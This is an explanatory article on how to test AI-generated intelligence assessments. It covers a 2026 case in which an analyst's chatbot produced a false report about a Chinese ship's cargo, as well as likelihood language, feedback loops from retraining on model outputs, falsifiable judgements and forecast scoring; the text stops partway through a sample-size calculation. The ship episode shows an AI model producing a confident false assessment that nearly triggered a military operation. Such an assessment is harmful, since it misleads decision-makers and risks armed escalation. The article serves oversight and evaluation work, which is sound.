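# Testing AI-generated intelligence assessments, and the feedback loops created by retraining on earlier outputs

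## What AI-generated intelligence assessments are and why they are hard to check

An intelligence assessment is an analyst's reasoned judgement about something hidden or in the future, meant to inform a decision. Governments use assessments to decide whether to board a ship, expel a diplomat or raise a terrorism alert. AI systems now write some of them and produce forecasts and scores used in others. These judgements are hard to check because the facts often stay hidden, and checking them becomes harder when developers train later models on what earlier ones wrote.

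In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese vessel in Middle Eastern waters was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed people familiar with the events. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two that military planes were in the air. According to the passages of CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials investigated the report only shortly before the planned operation. They found that a special operations command analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

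The analyst used AI twice, according to CNN's account as retold in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst first asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and produced the conclusion about nuclear components. The analyst then used AI to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources also described comparable earlier errors and a lack of joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

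One source called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. So even in the best-documented public case of its kind, outsiders have no ground truth, meaning knowledge of the facts from a source other than the judgement under test. They have the word of anonymous officials who traced how the report came about.

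### Raw reports, assessments and the language of likelihood

*AI and expertise*, written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, divides intelligence work into sensing and sense-making. Sensing means collecting raw reports of what a person said or a sensor recorded, for example by recruiting a source close to a foreign leader, photographing a missile site from a satellite, or intercepting a call between plotters. Sense-making combines many such reports into a view of what is going on. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the British system as running from tasking through collection to all-source assessment and then to the decision-maker, with much back and forth between stages. At the assessment stage, analysts apply professional judgement to incomplete information. AI can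 be used there or earlier, during collection.

Suppose a freight agent mentions "pump parts" in an intercepted call. A note of that remark is a raw report. The statement that the ship is carrying centrifuge components is an assessment, and it may be wrong even if the note is accurate. A chatbot can go from the report to the assessment in a few seconds without showing where one ends and the other begins.

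Congress demanded common standards for US intelligence analysis in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, sets them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has since had only technical amendments. The directive requires analysts to separate underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. When they express a likelihood, they must use one of two sets of terms, which share the same percentage bands.

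| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

An analyst's confidence in a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the event. Confidence depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst who has examined a fair coin can put heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. The same analyst might also put the chance that a reclusive leader is ill at 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because there is little evidence to go on. Readers easily confuse the two, so the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence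 level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. In the case of the Chinese ship, a statement of low confidence would probably have led a commander to ask to see the manifest. An analyst following the rule might have written (the wording is an illustration): "The ship is very likely carrying nuclear-related components. We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests on one manifest and a few intercepts."

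If a system uses "likely" as the directive defines it, then out of 100 separate judgements it marks "likely", between 55 and 80 should turn out true and 20 to 45 false. One false "likely" judgement is therefore weak evidence against the system, and an overseer needs to learn the outcomes of many such judgements to test it.

Accuracy is one of nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203, under which analysts should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. They should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, so that others can check the judgement "when all necessary information is available". Agencies must also review their products regularly against the standards. A reviewer can grade most of these from the text alone, by checking whether it describes its sources, considers alternatives and uses terms consistently, but to grade accuracy the reviewer has to know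 what happened. A language model can produce text that passes on sourcing, alternatives and consistency and still be wrong about the cargo.

### Written assessments, forecasts and scores

AI output in this field comes in three main forms, and each needs its own kind of test.

A written assessment, the form used in the ship case, is a page or more of prose that makes several claims, some about facts and some about intentions. The uncertainty is often expressed only by the choice of verb. Before anyone can mark the assessment right or wrong, someone has to break it into falsifiable claims, which are worded so that some possible observation would count against them.

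A forecast attaches a probability to a future event. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, asked ChatGPT how likely Russia and Ukraine were to reach a peace deal. It answered "Possible (30–50%)", using a scale the contributor had proposed. That range overlaps two of the directive's bands, "unlikely" and "roughly even chance", and the forecast has no deadline, so there is no date by which it can be judged to have failed. Vendors have much larger ambitions for forecasting. Anshu Roy, chief executive of Rhombus Power, told Fortune (2024) that predicting what adversaries are likely to do would bring one of the biggest shifts in national security. The company's system drew on more than 5,000 data streams at the time.

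Scores and labels are the shortest form of assessment. They are numbers or categories that a system attaches to a person, an object or an event. For example, a system might tag a satellite image "missile launcher", give a traveller a risk score of 0.83, or flag an overnight message that brings an analyst into the office. Roy spoke of tracking people and objects, and Fortune also reported that another company, Primer AI, advertised targeting among the uses of its technology. A label is the easiest of the three forms to grade, because it is either right or wrong about one thing, but services can generate far more labels than anyone could check by hand.

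One form often contains another. The ship report was a written assessment, but all of it depended on one label, the identity of the cargo.

### How far use has gone

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, has used machine vision for years. It now runs the imagery side of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and other imagery. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports a 2025 announcement by the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, that NGA was sending out products no person had touched. These products carry a standard label with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Software fills in a matrix on the label that shows whether a machine analysed the image, handled the dissemination, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence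 secretary and the president to know what they were looking at and to be able to ask further questions. He still saw a need for a human to double-check for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* covers the speech. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and says that no humans were involved in producing the report. Ellis dated the report to 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. Its subject is still secret, and so are any checks of its accuracy.

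Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The coworkers will help to draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, though people will stay involved, according to Government Executive (2026). Under that plan, AI both helps to write the judgements and does the first check on them, and neither task involves checking whether a judgement was true. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has since said that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach, according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). At the Pentagon, a strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety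 standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's findings, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

NGA's label improves provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what it passed through. Readers can see from the label that a machine did the work, but not how often the machine is wrong. Neither Whitworth nor Ellis gave an error rate in the reported remarks.

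### Why ground truth is scarce

A weather service learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right. Intelligence services seldom get that, for four reasons.

Secrecy is the obvious reason these assessments are hard to check, since the people who know the truth about a weapons programme are the ones hiding it. The question of how far Iran's nuclear work has gone, for example, has a definite answer, but outside analysts have no access to the officials and sites that would settle it. Secrecy within the intelligence service adds to the problem, because the analyst who wrote a judgement may lack clearance for the later report that disproves it.

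Assessments are also hard to check when the thing they are meant to detect is rare. Suppose one cargo ship in 10,000 carries prohibited weapons parts. A navy that searched 1,000 ships at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding none (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). It would know the truth about 1,000 ships but would probably have no example of what it wanted to detect. A useless system that called every ship clean would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

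Adversaries also lie, and Directive 203 requires analysts to weigh possible denial and deception when they describe a source. Deception can make both an assessment and the check on it wrong. If a smuggler has forged a manifest, a model that reads it and an inspector who relies on the same paperwork will agree, and both will be wrong. Adversaries who learn what a detector looks for will also change their habits, making last year's verified cases a poor guide to this year's.

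The last reason is that people act on assessments, which can change the outcome. If a service warns of an attack on a railway station, police fill the station and no attack comes, the warning may have been correct and saved lives, or it may have been wrong from the start, and the absence of an attack doesn't show which. Researchers call a prediction that changes its own outcome a performative prediction. Acting on an assessment can also reveal whether it was right, but this is often risky. Boarding the Chinese ship would have settled what was in the hold, but CNN noted that any US operation against a Chinese vessel could have escalated into armed conflict. Services search only where an earlier judgement gave them reason to, so they learn the truth about cases that looked suspicious and hardly ever about the rest. Statisticians call this distortion selective labels.

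### From output to training data

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers. In training, software shows the model many examples and adjusts those numbers until the model's output comes close to the answers that go with the examples. In a system that sorts images or cargo manifests, the answers are labels, such as "launcher" or "truck" for an image and "suspect" or "clear" for a manifest. A language model needs no separate labels for most of its training, because it learns to predict the next word of existing text, and that word is the answer. Retraining means doing this again with newer data. Developers do it because routes change, new equipment appears, and smugglers find new paperwork.

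The outcome then depends on where the newer labels come from. An inspector who opened the container can supply one. So can an experienced analyst, and Whitworth wants NGA's longest-serving staff to keep refining the agency's models. But the easiest source is the old model's output, which is already in the database. A model-made label is one that a model produced, or that someone copied from a model's output without an independent check. It is still model-made even if an analyst clicked "accept" and the record now carries the analyst's name.

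An example with invented numbers shows how such labels create a feedback loop. A model reads the manifests of 1,000 ships, 15 of which carry weapons parts. It marks 50 ships as suspect, 10 correctly and 40 wrongly, and marks the other 950 as clear, including 5 that carry weapons parts. Analysts have time to trace 10 of the 50 suspects. They find that 2 carry weapons parts and 8 do not, so they correct those 8 labels and leave the 990 labels they haven't checked as they are.

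A year later the developers retrain on this file. It holds 42 "suspect" labels, of which 32 are wrong and 10 right, and 958 "clear" labels, of which 5 are wrong. About three quarters of the ships the new model learns to treat as suspicious are innocent. This is a feedback loop, in which one model's outputs shape the data used to train a later model. If the developers also use the file as their test, a new model that reproduces it exactly will score 100 per cent, even though it repeats the 32 false alarms and misses the same 5 guilty ships.

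Text can travel the same route. If nobody had looked into the report on the Chinese ship, it would have stayed in the archive in the format of a conventional product. A chatbot that searches the archive could have cited it the next day to support another report, without any retraining. A language model later trained on the archive would have learned from it as another example of a sound assessment. Training on model-written text over several generations can also make a model's output less accurate and less varied, an effect researchers call model collapse.

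In December 2024, ODNI signed a standard on citing open sources, Federal News Network reported. According to MeriTalk, it also covers AI-generated reports, classification models and generative AI. If analysts follow the standard, and the citations stay attached when entries are copied between databases, developers can at least find the machine-written entries before they retrain. The citations don't show whether those entries are true. In the example of the 1,000 ships, only the 10 that the analysts traced can help to show that, and all 10 came from the model's own list of suspects.

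## How to state a judgement so that it can be proved wrong

An inspector can test a judgement about a ship's cargo only if the judgement rules something out. Finding that every container holds only pump parts would disprove "The ship is carrying centrifuge rotors". Almost nothing the inspector could find would disprove "The cargo may have links to a weapons programme", because somebody can always suggest a link.

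The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. If a theory predicts that an instrument will register a signal, and a working instrument registers none, the theory is false. A signal doesn't prove the theory true, because something else may have caused it. *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025) describes an analyst who reasons that a nuclear test would shake the ground, sees a seismic reading and concludes that there was a test, though an earthquake would also explain the reading.

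Intelligence services already have a technique modelled on Popper's ideas, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list rival explanations, look for evidence against each and favour the one with the least against it. Niemoczynski objects that Popper never concluded a theory was true because it had survived testing, and that the winning explanation may be the one nobody has tested properly. Niemoczynski counts only one proper academic trial of the technique, published by Dhami, Belton and Mandel in 2019, and says it found the technique ineffective.

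A claim that nobody can check may still be true. The warning sign is high confidence in such a claim.

### Why one outcome cannot refute "70 per cent likely"

Popper's criterion suits statements made without a probability, but most assessments carry one. As with the directive's "likely", a single miss is only weak evidence against a forecast of 70 per cent. A single hit also proves little, since events forecast at 40 per cent often happen. To deal with this problem, Popper proposed that investigators agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations, even though strict logic doesn't require it.

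Forecasters usually take a similar approach and test many judgements together. If 20 separate judgements are each given a 70 per cent probability, and those probabilities are right, about 14 should come true. The chance that 8 or fewer do is about 0.5 per cent, so an overseer can announce beforehand that 8 or fewer will count as failure. With 100 such judgements the test is much stronger, because 50 or fewer would come true only about once in 45,000 tries if the probabilities were right. Scoring rules, which turn such records into a single number, build on the same idea.

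These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. Twenty forecasts about one ceasefire tend to be right or wrong together, so they give the overseer little more evidence than a single forecast would. A judgement can be included in the set only if it gives a probability and its outcome can be clearly settled as yes or no.

### Why expected evidence must balance

The rules of probability also limit what an analyst may conclude from future evidence. If finding X would raise the probability of a threat, then looking for X and not finding it must lower that probability. The average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal today's estimate. If the average is higher, the analyst already expects to become more worried and should raise today's estimate.

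Take a service that puts the chance of a plot at 0.30. It expects to intercept suspicious chatter with probability 0.6 if there is a plot and 0.2 if there isn't. In 1,000 such cases the numbers would come out like this:

| | Plot | No plot | All cases | Probability of a plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatter | 180 | 140 | 320 | 180/320 = 0.56 |
| Silence | 120 | 560 | 680 | 120/680 = 0.18 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 300/1,000 = 0.30 |

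Chatter occurs in 32 per cent of cases and silence in 68 per cent. The weighted average is 0.32 × 0.5625 + 0.68 × 0.1765 = 0.18 + 0.12, which is 0.30 again.

The two changes need not be equal. Chatter adds 26 percentage points here and silence subtracts only 12, because silence is about twice as common. The gap widens when the evidence is rarer. If a defector brings out the plans in 2 per cent of real plots and never when there is no plot, a defector with plans would raise the probability from 0.30 to 1, while the lack of one would lower it only to 0.296. How much missing evidence should count depends on how likely the service was to find it if the threat were real.

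The rule also gives an overseer a way to test an AI system without knowing the ground truth. The overseer submits the same case file three times: once with nothing about intercepts, once with chatter added, and once with a note that listeners heard nothing. Suppose the answers are 0.30, 0.56 and 0.35. Any weighted average of 0.56 and 0.35 is at least 0.35, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, whatever the facts are. A system can pass this test and still be badly informed, but one that fails in this way is treating silence as a reason for alarm without having allowed for that in its first estimate.

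### When analysts read missing evidence as concealment

In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the official American estimates of Soviet strategic forces, as an experiment in competitive analysis. The official estimate was that the Soviet navy had little potential to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within the next ten years. Team B disagreed. In a report released by the CIA, it argued that the Soviet Union had invested heavily since the mid-1960s in detection methods that don't rely on sound, such as magnetic sensors and the study of submarine wakes. Given that effort, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some such systems.

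Team B would surely have counted it in favour of its view if American analysts had seen a deployed system, so it could not also count the lack of a sighting in favour. Suppose the probability that a system was in service starts at 0.40, and American collectors had an even chance of noticing one. Seeing nothing lowers the probability to 0.25 (0.20/0.80). If the collectors would have noticed only one system in ten, it falls to 0.375. It can't rise, because collectors are at least as likely to see nothing when there is no system as when there is a hidden one.

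Team B hedged by writing only that the Soviets "could" have deployed something, and by admitting that nobody could forecast their success with any assurance before a thorough review. It was certain only that the probability was not zero. No observation can contradict that claim, so it cannot be tested.

Later evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Soviet engineers built a wake detector, called SOKS, and the blog GeoGarage (2017) describes its use on Russian attack submarines. If "some operational systems" means any device at sea, Team B's guess was right. The official estimate could have been right too, since it concerned detection on a scale that would threaten the whole American missile-submarine force. The two sides had not agreed on a detection range or a number of submarines, so each could have cited SOKS as evidence for its own view.

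Opinions of the wider exercise still differ. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing several bad habits, including mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks the way one's own side does. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained that Team B had put much of its effort into criticising old estimates, although the agreed task was to produce alternatives to the current one. If Team B had produced rival estimates of the same quantities, later readers could have compared them with events.

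The American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 is a clearer case, because investigators later searched the country. Most agencies judged that Iraq wanted a batch of high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a presidential inquiry's 2005 report, describes how analysts dismissed contrary evidence. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. When satellite images from 2001 contradicted what an informant codenamed Curveball had said about mobile biological weapons plants, analysts again attributed this to deception. The commission concluded that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved" about the tubes. After the war, the Iraq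 Survey Group found that rockets best explained the purchase.

The analysts were right to discount Iraq's denial, since a guilty government and an innocent one would both have said the tubes were for rockets. But they were wrong to treat the denial as support for the centrifuge theory. The tubes' match with rocket dimensions was much stronger evidence, even for someone who expected deception. In an invented example that is generous to the centrifuge theory, an analyst starts with a probability of 0.80 for centrifuges. The analyst thinks a secret centrifuge programme would copy the exact rocket dimensions half the time, while a rocket programme would use them nine times in ten. The match should then lower the probability of centrifuges to 0.69 (0.40/0.58).

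A judgement is testable in practice only if somebody can make the observation that would count against it. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source would have changed their minds, but the United States had no such source in Iraq and little prospect of getting one.

Analysts can also go wrong by counting sightings without considering how often anyone looked. Satellite collection against suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002. Analysts who didn't know this concluded that activity at the sites had increased, when much of the apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures. An indicator like "more lorries at the depot" needs to be a rate, such as lorries per satellite pass.

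### How to allow for concealment

Analysts make the opposite mistake when they forget that adversaries hide things. In November 1990 American agencies had detected no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days around the time of the 1962 missile crisis. Lacking photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there. Without flights there would be no U-2 photographs whether or not there were missiles, so the lack of photographs was no evidence either way.

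Niemoczynski argues that falsification does not work when a government can suppress the evidence, and proposes that analysts instead rate from 1 to 5 how well each explanation fits each piece of evidence, then add up the ratings. In a hypothetical case, instruments in India pick up ambiguous seismic signals but no radioactive isotopes, while satellites show construction at known test sites. "Concealed testing" scores highest, with 20 points, against 15 for natural tremors and 11 for no testing.

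That result has two problems. The "natural tremors" and "no testing" hypotheses both mean that India tested nothing, so their support should be combined, but the method treats them as competitors. The missing isotopes also can't favour a hidden test over an earthquake, because an earthquake leaves no fallout either. They are neutral if the concealment is perfect and count against a test otherwise. The argument for a hidden test therefore has to rest on the building work, which may still be good evidence.

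An analyst can include concealment in the calculation by putting numbers on it. In the earlier example, suppose half of all plotters are careless and produce chatter with probability 0.6, as before. The other half are disciplined and produce it with probability 0.2, the same as innocent people. The probability of chatter across all plots is now 0.4. Chatter raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.46 (0.12/0.26), and silence lowers it to 0.24 (0.18/0.74). Silence is therefore less reassuring than before, when it lowered the estimate to 0.18, but chatter is also less alarming. If every plotter were disciplined, neither would change the estimate from 0.30, so an analyst who says that the enemy never talks on the phone cannot also cite phone calls as evidence of a plot.

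In this example, silence slightly raises the probability of a disciplined plot, from 0.15 to 0.16, but lowers that of a careless plot from 0.15 to 0.08. The sentence "Silence makes a hidden plot more likely" is therefore true, but it will mislead a commander who reads nothing else, because the overall probability of a plot has fallen.

A cell that normally talks every day may go quiet before an attack, so unusual silence can raise the estimated probability of one. If silence raises the estimate, continued talk has to lower it, and the analyst should write this down before listening.

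The next step is to find a trace that even disciplined plotters can't easily remove, such as bomb ingredients. Suppose a search of the suspects' premises would find ingredients in 70 per cent of real plots, whether the plotters are disciplined or careless, and never where there is no plot. An empty search then lowers the estimate from 0.24, its value after the silence, to 0.09. The objection that the plotters store their materials elsewhere is fair if someone makes it before the search and estimates how often plotters do this. If people can add such explanations after every empty search, no number of searches will count against the plot.

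### How the definition of an outcome can hide errors

A forecast with a deadline and a probability can still be almost impossible to prove wrong because of the rule for deciding what happened. In May 2012, Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times that, according to officials, the Obama administration's method of counting civilian deaths from drone strikes in effect treated all males of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless there was "explicit intelligence posthumously proving them innocent" (Carnegie Council, 2012). American military doctrine doesn't define "military-age male", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, the similar term "fighting-age" could cover any male from 15 to 70.

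Under such a rule, a death counts as a mistake only if somebody investigates it and proves that the dead man was innocent. If investigators can identify only one in ten of the dead, the recorded error rate cannot exceed 10 per cent, even if all the dead were civilians.

In a hypothetical strike that kills ten men, investigators confirm that three were fighters and one was a shopkeeper, but can't identify the other six. The error rate is 10 per cent if the unidentified men count as combatants, 70 per cent if they count as civilians, and 25 per cent if they are left out. A targeting system tested on these records would look good or bad depending on the counting rule, which has nothing to do with the system's quality.

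The White House declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked about the Times report, but an anonymous official said it was "not wrong" that the administration made such an assumption when fighting-age men were in a house where it knew people were building explosives or plotting an attack. That is a narrower assumption than one covering everyone in a strike zone. The Intercept (2014) repeats the Times's account of unease inside the CIA, where one official complained of colleagues who "count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are".

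ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (July 2016) gave a fuller official answer. It denied that the government deemed all military-age males near a target to be combatants. It also included people in the non-combatant range when there was too little evidence to call them combatants, the reverse of the rule the Times had described. For 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015, it gave 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. Non-governmental organisations' estimates ran from more than 200 to slightly more than 900 non-combatant deaths. ODNI attributed the difference to intelligence that outsiders lack and to deliberate misinformation in local media, and acknowledged that nobody could determine exact numbers in the areas where the strikes took place. Both explanations are plausible, but the summary doesn't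 give the number of unidentified dead, so a reader can't work out how far the totals depend on the counting rule.

The Israeli army's two methods of counting dead militants in Gaza gave very different totals. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, an Israeli intelligence database named about 8,900 militants as certainly or probably dead by May 2025. An older tally without names, which relied largely on commanders' reports, had reached about 17,000 several months earlier. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by May, so militants would make up 17 per cent of the dead by the named list and 32 per cent by the older tally. Neither percentage is ground truth, because the list omits fighters whom nobody could identify and the ministry's total may be too low. The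 army at first did not dispute the figures, then three weeks later called them incorrect.

An AI system gets its definition of a category from its training labels. Israeli forces reportedly used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. A source quoted by GZERO Media said that its training data included staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, who "aren't considered militants". If the test labels used the same wide definition, flagging a ministry clerk would count as a success. Fortune (2024) reported that the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as a database.

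The remedy is to settle the definition before the outcome is known, and to allow "undetermined" as a third answer beside yes and no. An overseer can then report the error rate twice, once counting all undetermined cases as errors and once counting none of them. For the ten men above, that gives a range of 10 to 70 per cent. A range this wide is a reason to investigate more of the deaths before quoting a single figure.

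### How to turn a vague paragraph into a testable record

In this invented example, an AI system writes on 1 March 2027: "Increased activity at the northern port suggests that the government may be preparing to send advanced missiles to its allies on the island in the near term. The absence of visible shipments is consistent with known concealment practices."

An analyst first separates the claims. Satellites can already measure the activity at the port. The government's intention is hidden and may stay hidden. Somebody could witness a delivery, so the analyst builds the record around that.

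The delivery forecast has to reflect the doubt about every step it depends on. The WMD Commission found that the 2002 Iraq estimate failed to do this. Analysts inferred from movements at ammunition depots that Iraq had added to its chemical stockpile in the previous year, but did not carry forward their doubt about whether the movements involved chemical weapons. The movements turned out not to involve them. If one step depends on another and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the conclusion has a 49 per cent chance.

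Next the analyst needs a probability. Missiles reached the island in 10 of the past 50 quarters, so the starting figure is 0.20. Port activity like this came before 70 per cent of those deliveries, and also occurred in 30 per cent of the quarters without a delivery. The estimate is therefore 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37.

The analyst then chooses an observation that could lower the estimate of 0.37 and estimates the effect of concealment. Half of past deliveries were loaded in the open, where a series of clear satellite passes would show missile crates with probability 0.9. The other half were loaded under cover, where the probability is 0.3. On average the passes would reveal 60 per cent of deliveries. They would also show similar crates in 5 per cent of quarters without a delivery. Seeing no crates would lower the estimate to 0.20, and seeing some would raise it to 0.88. Crates should appear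 in about 25 per cent of cases, so the weighted average of the two results equals the original estimate (0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.37).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An anti-ship missile arrives by sea at the island's only harbour |
| Threshold | At least one complete missile; launchers and loose parts do not count |
| Deadline | 31 May 2027, counting from 1 March |
| Deciding source | An international inspection mission that opens all cargo landed at the harbour and reports by 30 June. If it misses any cargo and finds no missile, the outcome is "undetermined" |
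| Probability | 0.37 |
| What would lower it | At least five clear satellite passes by 30 April with no missile crates on the quay: 0.20 |
| What would raise it | Missile crates on the quay in those passes: 0.88 |
| What would leave it unchanged | Cloud that hides the quay on every pass |

On the same day, the analyst locks the record, which contains the original paragraph, the model version, the instructions the model received and the sources it used. Software computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text, and an office independent of the authors keeps both. Each later estimate gets its own dated entry, and nobody overwrites the first. The log also includes any action taken on the warning, such as a naval patrol, because action can change the outcome.

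By 30 April the satellites have made six clear passes and found no crates, and the analyst adds a second estimate of 0.20. By 31 May the inspectors have opened all the cargo from eleven ships and found no missile, and their June report settles the outcome as "no". The overseer files both estimates with the system's other judgements, because one "no" can't refute a forecast of 0.37. The original paragraph contained no estimate to file, and the evidence could not have proved it wrong. In June the government "may" still be preparing, the "near term" has not run out, and the empty harbour is consistent with concealment.

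## How to score judgements whose outcomes become known

The port forecast gave two estimates, 0.37 in March and 0.20 at the end of April, and the event did not happen. A common way to score such estimates is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The March estimate scores 0.37², or about 0.14, and the April estimate scores 0.20², or 0.04. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A system's Brier score is the average over all its settled forecasts.

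Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome removes the reward for exaggeration. An analyst who believes that an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty. Without squaring, the honest forecast would score 0.42 on average, which is worse than the 0.30 for claiming certainty.

### The three parts of the score

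For example, a system might forecast whether each of ten ships will call at a sanctioned port within a month. It gives five of them a probability of 0.2 and the other five 0.8.

| Stated probability | Ships | Ships that called | Share that called | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 2.20 |

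The Brier score is 2.20/10 = 0.22. It splits into three parts:

- Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the base rate times its complement, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and it is largest when half the events happen.
- Discrimination, which forecasters also call resolution, measures how far the groups differ from the base rate. One group came in at 0.20 and the other at 0.60, each 0.20 away from 0.40, so discrimination is 0.20² = 0.04.
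- Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. The first group was exactly right and the second was off by 0.20, so the average squared gap is (0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.02.

The score equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error: 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22.

The split helps an overseer decide what to fix. If the system had given 0.6 instead of 0.8, its calibration error would have been zero and its score 0.20. Developers can often correct that kind of error afterwards with a simple adjustment. Poor discrimination is harder to fix. A system that gave all ten ships 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.24, but it would not help a navy decide which ship to follow.

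Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a system by. Even if 0.8 were exactly the right probability for each of five ships, three or fewer would call about 26 per cent of the time.

### Why a system that always says "no attack" can score well

Suppose a country's railway stations are attacked in 10 of 1,000 weeks. A system that forecasts a probability of zero every week is almost always right, like the useless system that called every cargo ship clean. Its Brier score is 0.01, which looks far better than the 0.22 for the ten ships only because attacks are rare.

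A skill score corrects for this by comparing the system with a forecaster who knows only the base rate. It is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to the base-rate forecaster's. A score of 1 is perfect, zero means the system did no better than the base-rate forecaster, and a negative score means it did worse. The third system in the table gives 20 weeks an attack probability of 0.3 each and the other 980 weeks 0.004 each. Six of the attacks fall in those 20 weeks.

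| Forecast | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.0100 | −0.01 |
| Always 0.01 (the base rate) | 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.3 in 20 weeks, 0.004 in the rest | 0.0082 | 0.17 |

The ten-ship system has a skill score of 1 − 0.22/0.24 = 0.08, so it has more skill than the system that always predicts "no attack", despite a Brier score 22 times as high. Counting correct calls wouldn't separate the three systems in the table, because none of them ever gives an attack a probability above 50 per cent, so each is counted as correct in 990 weeks.

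The base rate should come from earlier years, because nobody knew this year's rate when the forecasts were due. The overseer should also consider how few events the result depends on. If three of the six attacks in the 20 weeks had fallen in other weeks, the third system's skill would have dropped from 0.17 to slightly below zero.

### How many outcomes a test needs

A vendor claims that 90 per cent of its system's "suspect" calls are right, and an overseer fears that the true figure is 80 per cent. The overseer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of failing a system that deserves its 90 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance of catching one that gets only 80. The standard formula for the number of resolved judgements is:

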